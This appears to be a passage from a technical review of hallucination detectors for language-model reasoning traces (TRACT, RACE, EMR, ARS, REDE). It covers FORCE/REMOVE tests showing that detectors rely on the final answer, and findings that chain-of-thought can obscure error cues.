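The first seven detectors' scores on unaltered traces are shown only in a plot, so the exact drop is available only for TRACT, the researchers' own detector. On MATH-500, TRACT's score fell from 78.9 to 71.7 under FORCE and to 73.8 under REMOVE. Across all four benchmarks, it fell from 69.6 to 67.2 under FORCE and to 68.0 under REMOVE. The other detectors' scores can still be usefully compared with 50, the score expected from guessing, and between the two conditions.

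EMR measures how often the samples repeat the same answer. FORCE makes all the answers identical, so every question gets the same value and EMR necessarily scores 50. This isn't a defect, since EMR was never presented as a way to assess reasoning, but it does show that EMR's success is not evidence about the quality of a trace.

RACE's result is more damaging because RACE is meant to evaluate reasoning as well as answers. Its scores also vary widely around their averages. For Gemma-3-27B, it scored 76.2 under FORCE and 54.7 under REMOVE on the object-swapping puzzles, but 24.3 and 59.0 on the science questions. The 24.3 means that when the correct answer was forced onto every response, RACE usually rated bad derivations as more trustworthy than good ones, even though the reasoning had not changed.

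When the researchers gave the detectors traces one step at a time, RACE and EMR reacted most strongly when the final answer appeared. Most of the other detectors reacted to the first few steps and then changed little.

Neither test isolates the reasoning perfectly. FORCE puts a right answer after a derivation that reached a different one, and a detector may react to that mismatch, as RACE's alignment signal is meant to. REMOVE deletes the answer announcement, but the answer may still appear in an earlier line such as "so x = 12". Zollicoffer and colleagues call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Failing them shows that a detector depends on how the answer is presented, but a detector may pass and still depend on something else that has little to do with logic.

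### TRACT measures style

TRACT combines 11 simple measures of a trace's text, on the theory that correct reasoning settles down while incorrect reasoning wanders. Some measures use a single trace, such as how many questions it contains, whether words like "maybe" and "however" become more frequent towards the end, and whether step lengths become more erratic. Others compare traces. For example, if the last steps of two traces contain ten distinct words in total and share six of them, their divergence is 0.4. Higher divergence counts as a sign of error.

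These measures did better than the alternatives in most of the tests, but TRACT scored 44.6 for Amazon's Nova Pro on the object-swapping puzzles, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also say that TRACT is not a proof checker. An invented citation such as "By the Varga–Osterholm theorem, the sequence converges" is short, direct and free of hedging, so TRACT would probably score it as settled reasoning. It might detect a problem if the model invented a different theorem in each of the ten samples, since the vocabulary would diverge.

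A detector that only needs to predict whether an answer is right should use both the trace and the answer. Combining TRACT with EMR, a count of repeated answers, raised the average AUC for Nova Pro from 59 to 79 on unaltered traces. The combined score does not measure how sound the argument is, however, because it also depends on how often answers repeat.

Most of the five models were also ordinary models prompted to work step by step, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. The traces of current reasoning models can be many times longer, and it is not clear that the same stylistic signs appear in them.

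### Reasoning can hide the signs of an error

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that reasoning often makes errors harder to detect. They had models answer multiple-choice questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, and used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option as a simple detector. The table shows the results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

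| Model | Accuracy | Uncertainty (entropy) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 80.0 → 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 54.6 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 10.6 | 71.8 → 64.2 |

The models answered more questions correctly and became much more certain, but their certainty became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Once a trace contains an argument for option B, the model assigns B a high probability whether or not the argument is sound.

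Part of the fall in AUC could be a selection effect, because reasoning may correct the easy errors and leave those that are hard to detect anyway. But selection doesn't seem to explain the whole fall. On science questions that the DeepSeek model still got wrong after reasoning, its wrong options tended to have low probabilities without reasoning and high ones with it.

In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun and wrongly answered "during the summer". When the model answered without reasoning, a detector gave the answer a high hallucination score. With reasoning, the model wrote some steps about the Earth's orbit before giving the same wrong answer, and the detector gave it only an average score.

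In further tests on open questions and summaries, performance fell less for detectors that compare several responses than for those that use internal states or ask the model how sure it is. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with FORCE, because the more robust methods include those that depend heavily on the final answer.

### Reshaping and filtering the signal

Two later methods try to recover the signal. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, start from the idea that a wrong answer is often unstable. Their method, ARS, works as follows:

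1. Let the model finish its trace, then add a little random noise to its activations just before it starts to answer.
2. Let it answer from there, and repeat this several times.
3. Note which of the new answers agree with the original one.
4. Train a small transformation of the activations that places agreeing answers close together and disagreeing ones far apart.
5. Run an ordinary probe on the transformed activations.

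Steps 1 to 4 need no human labels, and the noise is needed only during training. On MATH-500, ARS raised the AUC of a standard probe from 67.0 to 78.2 for the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Rewording or deleting parts of the trace instead of adding noise gave worse results, and rewording lowered the AUC of all four detectors the researchers tried to about 50.

Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, remove unhelpful steps instead. They found that many steps in long traces are irrelevant or repeat something a later step covers. Their method, REDE, finds these steps without human labels by using attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, informative steps received about three times as much attention from the final answer as irrelevant ones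 and twice as much as repetitive ones. REDE learns from this pattern to recognise the unhelpful steps, deletes them and passes the rest to a detector. In one test, it worked best when it deleted 70% of the steps. On a set of competition mathematics problems, REDE raised the AUC of a standard probe for Qwen3-8B from 81.1 to 87.1.

These gains are less certain than they appear from the reported decimals. Both papers report AUCs for RACE and ARS using the same model, Qwen3-8B, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

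| Detector | Zhang and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 67.6 | 80.8 |
| ARS, with the same unsupervised probe | 86.6 | 81.9 |

ARS beats RACE by 19 points in the paper that introduced ARS and by one point in the other. Each test used about 204 questions, so chance could explain several points, but probably not the 13-point difference in RACE's score between the papers. The two papers share a senior author and used the same model to judge correctness, so the discrepancy more likely comes from the choice of questions, the settings or each team's implementation of RACE. Comparisons within one paper, such as the same probe before and after filtering, are safer than rankings of rival methods.

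### False citations were not the target

These experiments usually tested whether detectors could catch wrong final answers, and none tested them specifically on false citations. Lu and colleagues also labelled incorrect or unsupported steps, which could include an invented source, but their multi-step factual questions and reasoning puzzles rarely call for a reference to the literature.

For the cosine problem, a detector trained on final answers would learn to accept faulty reasoning, because all five faulty solutions would be labeled "correct". If the detector flagged the one with the Varga–Osterholm theorem, that would count as a false alarm, and removing the flag would improve the detector's score.

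A direct test would use pairs of traces that reach the same correct answer and differ at only one step, where one cites a real theorem that applies and the other cites an invented one. A detector that responds to the citation should give the trace with the invented theorem a higher suspicion score, while one that depends on the answer should score both about the same.
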